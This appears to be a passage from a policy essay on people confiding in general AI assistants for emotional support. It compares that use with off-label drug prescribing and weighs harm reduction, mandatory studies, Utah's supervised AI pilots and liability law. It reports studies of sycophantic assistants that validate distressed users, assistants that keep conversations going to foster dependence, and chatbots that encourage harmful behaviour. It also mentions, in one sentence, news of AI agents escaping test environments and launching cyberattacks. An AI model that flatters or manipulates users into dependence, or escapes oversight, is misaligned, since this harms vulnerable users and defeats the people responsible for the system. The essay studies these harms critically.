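A fourth view holds that easier access to general assistants can justify some extra risk, the same reasoning that was behind the clozapine decision. People confide in these assistants because other help is scarce, expensive or hard to ask for, and many will continue whatever the developer intended. On this view, the developer should therefore keep the assistant open to these users and make this use safer.

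Public health workers call this approach harm reduction. A needle exchange, for example, gives clean needles to people who inject drugs without requiring them to stop. The comparison understates the value of emotional support, which may do many people good. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) wrote *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups. They describe reducing harm and promoting wellbeing as "two sides of the same coin", and argue that an assistant that cuts off a conversation with someone in crisis may harm that person by abandoning them.

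### Why people don't turn to someone else

Nearly half of US adults with a mental illness received no treatment in 2024, and more than 163 million Americans live in areas short of mental health providers, according to figures cited in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026). Having insurance doesn't always help. A 2014 study cited in *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots* (Palmer and Schwan, 2025) found that 45% of US psychiatrists did not accept insurance.

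People with the greatest need seem especially likely to use chatbots. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have sought help from it with their mental health, as have almost half of those in severe psychological distress. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports a figure of nearly 3% among adolescents in England, but a markedly higher one among marginalised and vulnerable young people. They generally used chatbots alongside other help.

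The scarcity of professional care only partly explains why people turn to AI for emotional support. Varadarajan and colleagues analysed Reddit posts about AI and distress, then used the results to design a survey of 202 US adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support in the past year. Most (71.3%) were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%). About half as many said they could not afford professional help (30.7%). About one in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them cared for her husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, and nobody else could have watched him if she had gone into hospital.

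Nearly all of these participants had seen a professional at some point, since 94.6% had received a diagnosis. The survey therefore probably understates how much access to assistants matters to people who have never seen one. But it suggests that training more therapists would not end the demand for assistants.

Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, asked 24 frequent users, mostly in the UK, to keep diaries for two weeks and then interviewed them. All 24 cited convenience, and 17 felt safer from judgment or gossip than they would with a person. Half worried about flattery and dependence. The American public is more sceptical. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. More respondents thought chatbots hurt than helped people who use them for social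 and mental health support. Neither group's opinion settles the matter, because frequent users are mostly people who find that chatbots suit them, and many in the wider public haven't tried using chatbots this way.

### A proposal for "harm-reduction compliance"

In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Duke University call emotional support an "off-label" use of chatbots and propose rules for it. In August and September 2024, they interviewed 21 US adults who used a chatbot for mental health support at least once a month. Most used ChatGPT, though two used only Replika, a companion app. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who already worried about it.

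Ten participants said they couldn't afford professional help or couldn't get it for other reasons. Seven wrongly believed that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protected their conversations. HIPAA covers health care providers, insurers and certain businesses that work for them, and most chatbot companies are none of these. Thirteen participants feared that employers, insurers or others might see what they had written. Even so, 11 took no precautions, and nobody wanted to stop using the chatbot.

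Users who took precautions mostly hid their identities. One woman asked the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old character and discussed her own problems as if they were the character's. Others guarded their credit card numbers more carefully than their accounts of trauma, because they could imagine what a thief would do with a card. Kwesi and colleagues call this "intangible vulnerability".

Their proposal would not give developers a therapist's responsibility for users. When a conversation turned to serious distress, the assistant would say that it is not a licensed therapist and link to confidential crisis support. The company would store chats only briefly unless the user chose otherwise. Outside auditors would check how it handled data, and a narrow duty of "harm-reduction compliance" would require the company to collect as little data as possible and disclose what it shared.

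The interviews support the storage rule better than the warning. Thirteen participants never read privacy policies and most never changed their settings, so a protective default would cover even users who ignore policies and warnings. But the proposal mainly concerns data, so a company could comply fully and still offer a model that agrees with whatever a distressed person believes.

### Eighteen users over six months

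*Engagement-Optimized Care*, by Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), addresses that gap. The researchers recruited 18 US adults who already used general assistants for their emotional health at least weekly, and followed them in stages over six months. They interviewed all 18. Eight kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups, and eight gave a final interview.

Most participants had started using AI assistants for work, study or planning and drifted into personal matters without noticing. Many had lost therapy because of cost, insurance or a move. One had told an online therapy service that $200 was too much, and could not afford the reduced rate either. Participants valued getting immediate help without judgment and being able to put their feelings into words.

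Several also found the assistant hard to leave. One said it "won't let you have the last word", and another told it to stop asking questions, but it replied once more. Conversations in the diaries lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours. A man who had built a romantic persona in ChatGPT described something like withdrawal when he cut back. When OpenAI retired the model behind the persona, he felt the company had "lobotomized" her.

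Many participants understood these risks and kept using the assistants because they had few alternatives. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that telling users more about the risks will not solve a problem caused by a lack of options. They want assistants to have natural stopping points, to become less engaging when a conversation grows long or repetitive, and to challenge users without being asked. They also want developers to treat sycophancy as a safety failure.

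The study gives better evidence of how reliance develops than of how often it does. The volunteers were few and probably more reflective than most users, and the researchers excluded anyone in acute distress. They also acknowledge that they considered existing AI governance inadequate before they began.

### The case against medical device rules

Supporters of open access worry that medical device rules would take away affordable help. Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* objects to the FDA's annual registration fee of $11,423 and to the cost of producing evidence before a product is sold and reports afterward. The article argues that mental health chatbots teach coping skills and offer conversation, but do not diagnose or treat anyone.

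The fee would hardly matter to OpenAI, though trials would cost far more. The article mainly defends wellness apps such as Ash and Wysa, which it contrasts with ChatGPT and Claude because the apps' makers designed them for sensitive conversations. That contrast weakens the case for leaving general assistants alone.

Palmer and Schwan make a more careful argument about access. The therapy apps that the FDA reviews are available only on prescription and alongside ordinary treatment, so people without a clinician can't get them and turn to products that nobody has reviewed. Palmer and Schwan call this the "funneling problem". If regulators applied the same rules to general assistants, some users would presumably move to companion apps or to models run on their own computers, where no developer could add safeguards.

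Comfort is also hard to distinguish from treatment. Palmer and Schwan point out that therapists don't share a single theory or method. Their work counts as therapy largely because of their training, their notes and treatment plans, and the ethical code that binds them. An assistant has none of these, so a regulator could not easily tell from a transcript whether it was offering comfort or treatment.

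The argument from free expression compares assistants to books. Nobody needs a government's permission to publish advice on grief, and adults may read whatever they find consoling, so requiring approval before an assistant can offer the same advice in conversation looks like licensing speech. Palmer and Schwan reject a version of this argument that also covers videos and podcasts. One could answer that misleading books need regulation too, but they prefer to stress that a book, unlike an assistant, does not collect its reader's secrets or adapt its message from minute to minute to hold the reader's attention.

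Those differences justify rules about data and manipulative design more readily than rules about which ideas an assistant may express. A ban on selling transcripts, for instance, would not restrict the advice an assistant could give. Palmer and Schwan themselves suggest voluntary certification, a free screening tool for serious conditions, and independent audits. They accept that certification would not stop people from seeking therapy from general models.

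### What a ban on off-label prescribing would cost

A ban on off-label prescribing would deprive many cancer and psychiatric patients of treatment. Allowing only proven uses would especially harm children, pregnant women and people with rare diseases, because manufacturers have often left them out of trials.

Something similar could happen with chatbots. Palmer and Schwan expect strict standards to push companies towards common, profitable conditions and away from poor or high-risk groups. Varadarajan and colleagues note that chatbot trials tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions. Even the hypothetical device that the FDA's advisers discussed was only for people aged 22 or over.

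The parallel shows that lack of approval is a poor reason for a ban, but it can't show that the use is beneficial. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), specialist chatbots can bring small-to-moderate improvements in managing depression, but this isn't evidence about general assistants.

The people whom trials neglect may also face the most danger. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants with and without suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits from AI, but those with such thoughts reported more harm. The researchers asked whether a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. At least one of these was reported by 44.1% of participants without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% of those with them, and 90.5% of the 21 participants who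 had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year.

These are people's own recollections, and illness may affect both what they ask a chatbot and how they remember its answers. But the pattern is a problem for anyone who defends open access on behalf of the most vulnerable users. Their argument works only if developers reduce the harm to those users, even if the average user has a good experience.

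### When the developer profits from dependence

The main objection to this view is that developers are the wrong party to trust. A developer that earns more when people keep talking has a reason to believe that people need its product and to describe their dependence as support. A participant in Volpato and colleagues' study reasoned that a company would lose customers if its AI always opposed them. Vecchione and colleagues cite an update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after users complained of excessive validation. OpenAI later admitted that it had not treated the problem as a reason to block the launch.

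The incentive depends on how the product makes money. A company that charges a flat monthly fee has little reason to want a four-hour conversation, since every reply costs it money, but it does have a reason to want customers who would be upset to cancel. A company that sells advertising has a more direct reason to want long conversations, and intimate ones too if it uses them to choose the advertisements.

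Survey respondents whose chatbots encouraged them to keep talking reported somewhat more reliance on AI, which fits the objection. But exposure to the harmful behaviours had almost no relationship with how often people used AI for emotional support. Shorter conversations alone would therefore probably not remove the harm, and a company could reduce sycophancy without driving users away.

Defenders of open access can reply that the profit motive is a reason to regulate features that exploit attachment, and that closing the service would punish users for the developer's incentives. If a mainstream assistant refused emotional conversations, its users might move to companion apps whose income depends even more on attachment. This reply is good only if someone other than the developer decides what counts as harm. Vecchione and colleagues therefore want publicly funded outside evaluations, access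 to interaction data for independent researchers, and incident reports to state attorneys general. Without such checks, a company could call its existing practices harm reduction without changing them.

### What a developer would have to do

A developer that accepted this view would still let people discuss their feelings with the assistant, but would change how it responds. The assistant would let a user say goodbye without asking another question. It would disagree when a user's account seemed one-sided, and suggest a break when the user raised the same worry for the fifth time. The developer would delay a new model that flattered users more than the old one, even if test users preferred the new one.

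In a crisis, the assistant would stay in the conversation while it helped the person find someone else. Saltz and Leibowicz contrast a bare hotline number with what clinicians call a warm handoff, in which one provider personally connects a patient with the next. According to their account of company policies in February 2026, when Google's Gemini detected a high risk of self-harm, it redirected users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while ChatGPT combined referrals with calming exercises. The harm-reduction view favours an approach closer to ChatGPT's, provided it works.

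The assistant should also mention friends and family. Survey participants whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted, whereas suggestions of professional or crisis help showed no such association. This may simply be because people with supportive friends get that suggestion more often. Still, the suggestion takes little effort to make, and it addresses the fear of being a burden that led many participants to use the chatbot.

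Confidentiality is harder to provide. Vecchione and colleagues propose that companies not use emotional disclosures for advertising or model training unless the user consents in advance and can later withdraw consent. At a minimum, the assistant should never promise secrecy, because a court can order the company to hand over the conversation. Survey participants who had received such promises reported relying on AI more, which suggests that the promises matter to people.

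A therapist may break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger. Saltz and Leibowicz ask whether an assistant's confidentiality should have a similar limit. As of February 2026, they knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or directly to human support. OpenAI had cited users' privacy as its reason. Some people avoid helplines because they fear the police or involuntary hospitalisation, and they may also avoid an assistant that could report them. In the survey, participants with the most signs of risk had the weakest preference for crisis resources or a human handoff over continued conversation. A developer could at least explain, before anyone confides in the assistant, when an employee might read a conversation and what could happen next.

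Deleting chats quickly would protect most users but would also have drawbacks. Some survey participants complained that their chatbot forgot what they had told it, and one felt worse as a result. Deletion would also destroy records that families such as the Raines rely on in court. Vecchione and colleagues would preserve some records under strict limits so that investigators could find out what went wrong. A developer could also let users keep their own copy, but this wouldn't help a family that couldn't open it.

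## The view that developers must study the use once it is widespread

On the last of the five views, once many people rely on an assistant for emotional support, the developer owes it to them to study how that use affects them, because it profits from the use and holds the records of it. Unless someone checks whether users end up better off, a developer that trains its assistant to disagree more, or to suggest calling a friend, is guessing that the change helps.

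This duty would apply whether or not the developer had promoted the use, and it doesn't presume that the use is good or bad. A duty to warn needs some evidence of harm and the case for open access needs some evidence of benefit, but there is little of either. *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, which the US Government Accountability Office published in November 2026, reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. The FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, and the office lists unproven effectiveness among the main problems.

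### Why companies leave established uses untested

A drug company gains little by testing a use that doctors have already adopted. *Off-label use of medicines in South Africa* (Ngcobo and Mathibe, 2024) explains that seeking approval for a new use late in a patent's life can cost more than the approval is worth. Once generic copies are on sale, a company that pays for a trial shares the benefit with its competitors. If the trial fails, the company may also lose existing sales.

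Approval can therefore come long after a use has spread. The FDA first approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, for irregular heartbeats. Doctors found that it also prevented migraines and prescribed it for that purpose for years before the FDA approved the use in 1979.

Developers have even less reason to run such trials. They don't need approval to keep serving people who confide in their assistants, a good result wouldn't give them exclusive rights, and a bad one would help the families who are suing them.

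### Paying and compelling companies to test drugs in children

The US Congress has faced this problem with children's medicines. Thaul writes in *FDA's Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe*, a report for Congress dating mostly from 2011, that companies had never tested 65% to 80% of drugs in children. Companies held back because the market was small, many parents did not want their children in experiments, and an injured child might have to be compensated for a lifetime of lost earnings.

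Doctors therefore extrapolated from adults, sometimes wrongly. Later research found that children under five needed higher doses of Neurontin for seizures than adults did. With fluvoxamine, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, adolescents needed more than adults and girls aged 8 to 11 needed less. Researchers could not show that buspirone, an anxiety drug, worked in children.

Congress first used a reward to encourage drug studies in children. Since 1997 the FDA has been able to ask a company for these studies and, if the company completes them, delay competing versions of the drug for another six months. The company gets the extension even if the studies show that the drug doesn't work in children. The reward is largest for bestselling drugs, which may not be the ones children most need, and patients, insurers and the government pay for it through higher prices. The reward has no value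 for a drug whose exclusivity has already expired, so the National Institutes of Health funds studies of some older drugs.

Making paediatric drug studies compulsory took longer. In 1998 the FDA issued a rule that required paediatric data with new drug applications. A federal court struck it down in 2002 because Congress had not given the agency the power to require such data. Congress granted that power in 2003, though the FDA can still defer or waive the studies.

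FDA's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*, a report to Congress on the years 2015 to 2020, credits the two laws with new paediatric information on the labels of more than 900 drugs. The publicly funded programme for older drugs has produced only three new labels by 2016 and seven more in the next five years.

Information about a drug's use in children still reaches the label about six years after the drug's approval. Such a delay would matter more for an assistant than for a drug, whose composition stays the same. ChatGPT is only four years old, and OpenAI has replaced the model behind it many times.

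### Studies after a drug is on sale

Congress gave the FDA a more general power in 2007. The agency can require a postmarketing study to assess a known serious risk, to investigate signs of one, or to look for one that existing data suggest. It must first decide that reports of side effects and its own monitoring of health records would not answer the question. It can order a clinical trial only if a less demanding study would not be enough.

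The FDA's 2007 power mainly covers safety risks, so the agency generally can't use it to make a company show that an off-label use works. A similar rule for assistants would probably lead to research on psychosis or suicide, but it might never reveal that months of comforting conversation had left people as depressed as before.

Sila (2018), in *Incentivizing Pharmaceutical Testing in an Age of Off-Label Promotion*, proposes that courts create a common-law duty for manufacturers to test a drug for each use for which they market it. The appeals court decision that cleared Alfred Caronia had made it easier for companies to promote untested uses, which gave them less reason to test. Sila considers the available regulations either too weak to change this or open to the same free speech challenge. Applied to AI assistants, the duty would cover a developer that advertised its assistant as a source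 of comfort, but not one that had said nothing while the use grew.

France has had a scheme that can cover uses the manufacturer never promoted. *Off-Label Medication* (Rusz, Ősz and colleagues, 2021) describes how the French medicines agency can issue a temporary recommendation for an off-label use when patients have no suitable alternative. The agency asks the manufacturer for all its information on the use, and doctors then monitor patients under a protocol, so that ordinary treatment produces evidence. Of these drug rules, France's is probably the best model for assistants, because people keep their access while the evidence accumulates. But it relies on doctors to follow the protocol, and most people who confide in an assistant do so without a doctor.

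### The Quebec study

The best-known evidence that untested uses are riskier is Eguale and colleagues' *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (2016), which followed 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions at primary care clinics in Quebec. According to MDedge's *Off-label prescriptions frequently cause adverse events*, nobody had studied the question systematically in adults before, partly because doctors don't usually have to record why they prescribe a drug. The Quebec clinics' electronic records had room for both the reason for a prescription and its outcome.

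Patients had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months of off-label use, compared with 12.5 for approved uses. After adjusting for other differences, the off-label rate was an estimated 44% higher. The result depended heavily on whether strong scientific evidence supported the off-label use.

| Type of off-label use | Adverse event rate compared with approved use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
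| All | 44% higher | 30% to 60% higher |
| Without strong evidence | 54% higher | 37% to 72% higher |
| With strong evidence | 10% higher | 12% lower to 38% higher |

The researchers concluded that well-supported off-label uses were as safe as approved ones. This slightly overstates the result, since the interval also allows for a moderate increase in risk. The estimate is imprecise because few off-label prescriptions were well supported. According to HMP Global Learning Network, 80.9% lacked strong evidence.

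Patients who received off-label drugs may already have been harder to treat, which could explain part of the 44%. This explains the difference between 54% and 10% less well, unless doctors reserved the poorly supported uses for their sickest patients.

A much smaller Italian study of 230 children, *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, found that about 13% of prescriptions led to an adverse reaction, whether they were off-label or not. The odds of a reaction were much higher for children who took two or three off-label drugs, but these children were probably more seriously ill.

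The Quebec study suggests that the evidence behind a use matters more than whether a regulator has approved it, which is the main reason for wanting studies. But it doesn't measure the risk of confiding in a chatbot, and it depended on a kind of record that developers don't have. OpenAI can see why someone started a conversation but seldom learns what happened to them afterwards, so even a careful analysis of its chat logs could not produce a comparable result.

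### Designing the duty for assistants

Emotional conversations are a small share of what assistants do, so a duty to study them that depended on that share might never apply. It would work better to base the duty on the number of people involved. A law could require studies once a million adults, or 100,000 minors, sought emotional support from an assistant in a month. These thresholds are arbitrary, but they would spare small companies. The law could require studies sooner if there were a cluster of serious incidents, as drug regulators do when there are signs of a serious risk.

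Choosing what to measure is harder. Researchers from three US universities discuss this problem in comments to the FDA, published by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2025). Evaluators can judge a heart device by whether it detects an abnormal heartbeat, but depression research relies mostly on questionnaires in which people rate their own symptoms. Standard tests of language models don't solve this problem, because they measure how a model behaves rather than whether users get better.

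A study that measured only symptoms would also miss emotional reliance. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* reports that people come to depend on chatbots in ways that look very different from their use of older digital health products. A study should therefore also measure whether participants see less of their friends and whether those who need treatment look for it.

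Serious harm is too rare for an ordinary trial to measure. If one user in 10,000 has a psychiatric emergency each year, a year-long trial with 2,000 participants would have 0.2 emergencies on average and about an 82% chance of having none. Two groups of 500,000 users would average about 50 emergencies each, enough for researchers to notice if one version of the assistant doubled the rate. Only a large developer has that many users, and it would still need health records or follow-up surveys to count the emergencies.

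A study's comparison group matters as much as its size. People who seek emotional support are already more distressed than other users, so comparing the two groups would make the assistant look harmful even if it helped. A developer could instead randomly assign consenting users to two versions of the assistant, for example one that encourages contact with friends and one that doesn't. That would show which version was better. To learn whether either was better than no assistant, researchers would have to recruit people who had not yet used one for support and offer it to only some of them, while making sure everyone could get help in an emergency.

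Developers already count conversations by topic without asking each user, but linking someone's chats to medical records, or experimenting on people in distress, should require explicit consent and approval from an ethics board. Thaul reports that an FDA ethicist set out further protections for research on children: the study must be scientifically necessary, parents must give permission, the child must agree, and the benefits must justify the risks. Requiring a parent's permission would probably exclude many teenagers who confide in a chatbot because they don't want their parents to know. Studies of the remaining teenagers could make the use look safer than it is.

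According to Stanford HAI, outside researchers usually test a version of the assistant offered to programmers, which lacks the memory and adjustable personality of the consumer app and may behave differently. The group therefore wants developers to give researchers access to the consumer app. It also wants a trusted outside body to run standard tests, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does for face recognition software.

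Reports of adverse events would supplement these studies. Users, relatives and clinicians could report a suicide attempt, a psychotic episode or a hospital admission to the developer, which would pass the report to a regulator. California already requires developers of companion chatbots to report their suicide protocols and related statistics each year. Stanford HAI welcomes this but wants the reports to follow a standard format and reach academic researchers. Adverse event reports can't be used to measure how common a harm is, because many cases go unreported and publicity about a lawsuit may prompt many people to report old ones. They are mainly useful for deciding what to study next.

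A developer might retire a model before a two-year trial of it ended, so it would need faster studies as well as long trials. Before each release, the developer could run quick tests for sycophancy and missed signs of danger. It could survey the same panel of volunteers every few months, whichever model they were using, and look for changes after an update. It would repeat a full trial only when a new model behaved very differently from the last one tested.

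### What developers publish and what regulators demand

Developers have published a good deal voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported how often people seek emotional support, and in October 2025 OpenAI released figures on how its models respond to people in distress. Most of this work describes conversations, not what happens to users later. One exception is a four-week trial of ChatGPT that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab in 2025. Stanford HAI praises companies for releasing such statistics but asks for more detail on how their classifiers work, how they consult clinicians and when they intervene to calm a conversation.

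Regulators can demand information that companies would rather keep private. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC (2025) asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they test for harm before and after release, what they tell users and parents about the risks, and how they use personal information from conversations.

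These questions go further than anything the companies had volunteered, especially on money. But the inquiry focuses on children, teenagers and chatbots that act as companions, and Anthropic was not among the recipients. The orders also cover only what a company already knows or does, so a company that had never measured whether its chatbot harmed anyone could truthfully answer that it had no results.

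The Commission later opened a separate, broader investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), it began in the summer of 2026 and concerns AI's risks to consumers. CBS News links it to growing worries about AI safety, including incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Emotional support may turn out to be a small part of the investigation.

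### Utah's acne pilot as a model of supervised release

Regulators can also ask for evidence while a product is still reaching its first users. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a year-long pilot in Utah of an AI system that prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. The system examines a scan of the patient's face and the patient's answers to a questionnaire, then chooses from a list of approved treatments. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

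ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's plan to introduce the system in stages. Two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, the AI prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians check a 10% sample each month and any case involving a side effect. To advance to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) differs slightly, reporting one physician in the first stage and daily reviews in the second.

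The state's contract adds protections that would suit emotional support. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may not sell users' data. It may share data with outside auditors vetted by the state, but only after removing identifying details from individual records. Its terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm, and a similar contract for an assistant should add psychological harm to that list.

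A developer could release a new model in the same way. Clinicians would read every conversation that a hundred volunteers had with it, then review a larger group's conversations afterward, then check samples. This would work less well than it does for acne. A dermatologist can tell from a face whether a prescription fits, but two good therapists might reply quite differently to the same message. The harms alleged in the lawsuits also took months to develop.

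Small stages can also miss rare harms. If 500 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Statisticians estimate this limit by dividing three by the number of patients. At a rate of 0.6%, 6,000 of a million users would have a serious adverse event.

Utah has tried an arrangement closer to emotional support, signing an agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, which develops a mental wellness app for teenage students. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* reports that the company had to refer severe cases to trusted adults. It also had 30 days to correct the problem if the app drifted into conversations that legally require a licensed therapist. The Utah Department of Commerce explains its approach by citing a shortage of mental health providers in most of the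 state's counties, and argues for gathering a year of data before changing the law permanently.

Many of Utah's doctors are unconvinced. An earlier pilot there lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board urged Utah to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so the acne app might still need FDA review.

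In the pilots, a company gives the state data and accepts supervision in return for relief from licensing rules. Most states have no such relief to offer OpenAI, because they already let people confide in ChatGPT. But Illinois could offer a temporary exemption from its ban on AI therapy to a company that agreed to a supervised study.

### Cost, privacy and conflicts of interest

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced in US states could produce a patchwork of rules that makes compliance harder without protecting children. Fifty different study requirements would be wasteful. But Ambrose favours transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms, and documenting harms requires studies. States could avoid most of the duplication by accepting a single protocol.

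The studies need not be ruinously expensive. Frost and colleagues give a figure of $26,000 per patient for late-stage drug trials, so a drug trial with 2,000 participants would cost $52 million. A trial of an assistant should cost much less, since participants could enrol online and there is no drug to manufacture. It could still be too expensive for a start-up, which is a good reason to apply the duty only to developers with more than a certain number of users.

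Privacy is a more serious objection. Kwesi and colleagues want companies to delete conversations quickly, but researchers who follow people for a year need to keep some data. Regular questionnaires and a few measures of use would often be enough, and researchers could ask only volunteers for their transcripts. Removing names from a transcript offers limited protection, because someone who describes a divorce, an illness and a small town may still be recognisable. Researchers could read the transcripts on the developer's computers without taking copies.

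A developer might also design a study to make its own product look good, or hide bad results, as GlaxoSmithKline allegedly did with Paxil. The developer should therefore pay for the research without controlling it. Under the paediatric exclusivity law, the FDA decides which studies to request. A regulator could do the same for assistants, and independent researchers could register their methods in advance, keep control of the results and publish them whatever they found.

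Making the studies independent would not remove developers' fear of lawsuits. A developer that discovers a danger creates evidence against itself, so it may prefer short studies that are unlikely to find one. A legislature could provide that the results do not by themselves prove negligence, much as the knowledge proviso prevents the FDA from inferring intent from knowledge alone. That protection should end if the developer learns of a serious risk and does nothing about it, so that the law does not let companies study a danger instead of fixing it.

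## Does the comparison with drugs hold without a prescriber or an approved use?

All five views borrow from drug law, which assumes that a doctor chooses the treatment and that a regulator has approved the drug for at least one purpose. Neither is true of a general assistant. One resulting difference gives developers a lighter duty than drug makers have, but most suggest a heavier one.

### A user who drifts from job applications to a divorce

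Suppose a bookkeeper called Ruth loses her job in January and asks a general assistant to improve her CV. In February she practises interviews with it and mentions that she is nervous. In March she tells it that her husband has left and asks how couples usually divide a mortgage, and it begins its reply with a few words of sympathy. By June she is talking to it about the divorce for an hour or more every night.

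| | A drug taken off-label | Ruth in January | Ruth in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prescribes? | A doctor | Nobody needs to | Ruth, without ever deciding to |
| What is on the label? | Approved uses, doses and warnings | A notice that the assistant can make mistakes | The same notice |
| What is the dose? | The amount the doctor sets | A few letters | An hour or more a night, with no set limit |
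| Who notices harm? | The patient or the doctor | Ruth or an employer | Perhaps nobody |
| Who reports it? | Doctors and patients may, and the manufacturer must pass reports on | Nobody needs to | Nobody has a clear duty to |

The January answers are harmless, since a bad cover letter does limited damage and somebody soon notices it. The March exchange is harder to classify. A question about a mortgage is a request for financial information, and a sympathetic reply is ordinary politeness. Off-label drug treatment begins when a doctor writes a prescription, but neither Ruth nor the developer could say when she began using the assistant for emotional support. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on how chatbots may amplify users' beliefs, calls the boundary between such uses "blurry" and notes that one person's use may shift over time. The lawsuits describe similar changes. According to the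 complaint that McGuireWoods (2025) summarises, Zane Shamblin first used ChatGPT for help with homework.

By June the gaps matter more. Drug makers test doses, but nobody has established whether an hour a night with the assistant is better or worse for Ruth than ten minutes. Her friends may notice that she has stopped phoning but not know why, and her doctor may not know either. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, cite a survey of nearly 1,700 US physicians in which 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI. They want doctors to ask routinely, and suggest that failing to ask might one day count as malpractice. They are concerned with advice about medicines, but the same question would also reveal Ruth's conversations.

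### No doctor judges the risk

A manufacturer must normally warn the people who use its product. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, US courts instead apply the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the manufacturer only has to warn the doctor. Writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Groban (2024) explained that once the manufacturer has adequately warned the doctor, the doctor is responsible for telling the patient what matters. If the doctor fails, the patient can sue the doctor but not the manufacturer. The main reason for the doctrine is that a doctor can weigh a drug's general risks against the needs of a particular patient.

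The New Jersey Supreme Court examined the doctrine's foundations in a case about Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin. The women who sued said the manufacturer had advertised it on television and in magazines without mentioning that removal could be painful and leave scars. O'Hern (1999), in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc*, listed four premises behind the doctrine:

- Courts do not want to undermine the relationship between doctor and patient.
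- The doctor, rather than the patient, makes the decision.
- Manufacturers have no effective way to communicate with patients.
- The risks are too complex for patients to understand without help.

The court thought that advertising to patients made all of these premises false except possibly the last, and it allowed patients to sue over advertisements that lacked adequate warnings. Courts disagree about this. A federal appeals court, applying Texas law, applied the doctrine to Norplant despite the advertising.

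That disagreement concerns products that a doctor still prescribes. Courts had already made exceptions where the doctor's role was small or absent. One court held that a polio vaccine's manufacturer had to warn people directly because no doctor at a mass immunisation clinic weighed the risks for each person. The highest court in Massachusetts required direct warnings for contraceptive pills, partly because women often chose the pill themselves and saw a doctor about it only once a year.

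Ruth has even less contact with a doctor about her use of the assistant than those patients had about their medicines. The developer has no doctor-patient relationship to disturb, and it can show her a message every night. Only the premise about complexity might still apply. Groban cites earlier decisions for the view that patients have "no way to evaluate" highly technical information about a treatment. But Ruth needs no medical training to understand that the assistant tends to agree with her. The lack of a doctor therefore strengthens the duty to warn users directly. Etkin and Joralemon reach a similar conclusion about chatbots that give patients advice on medicines, though they consider it unsettled whether strict liability, negligence or some other theory will apply.

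A claim might also be easier to prove without a prescriber. Michelle Himes had electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression and said the device's manufacturer had not warned her doctor that it could cause permanent memory loss. The court held that she could prove causation by showing that her doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment. If the doctor would still have recommended it, she had to show that a prudent person would have refused anyway. Ruth would have no doctor's recommendation to overcome, but she would still have to show that a warning would have made a difference.

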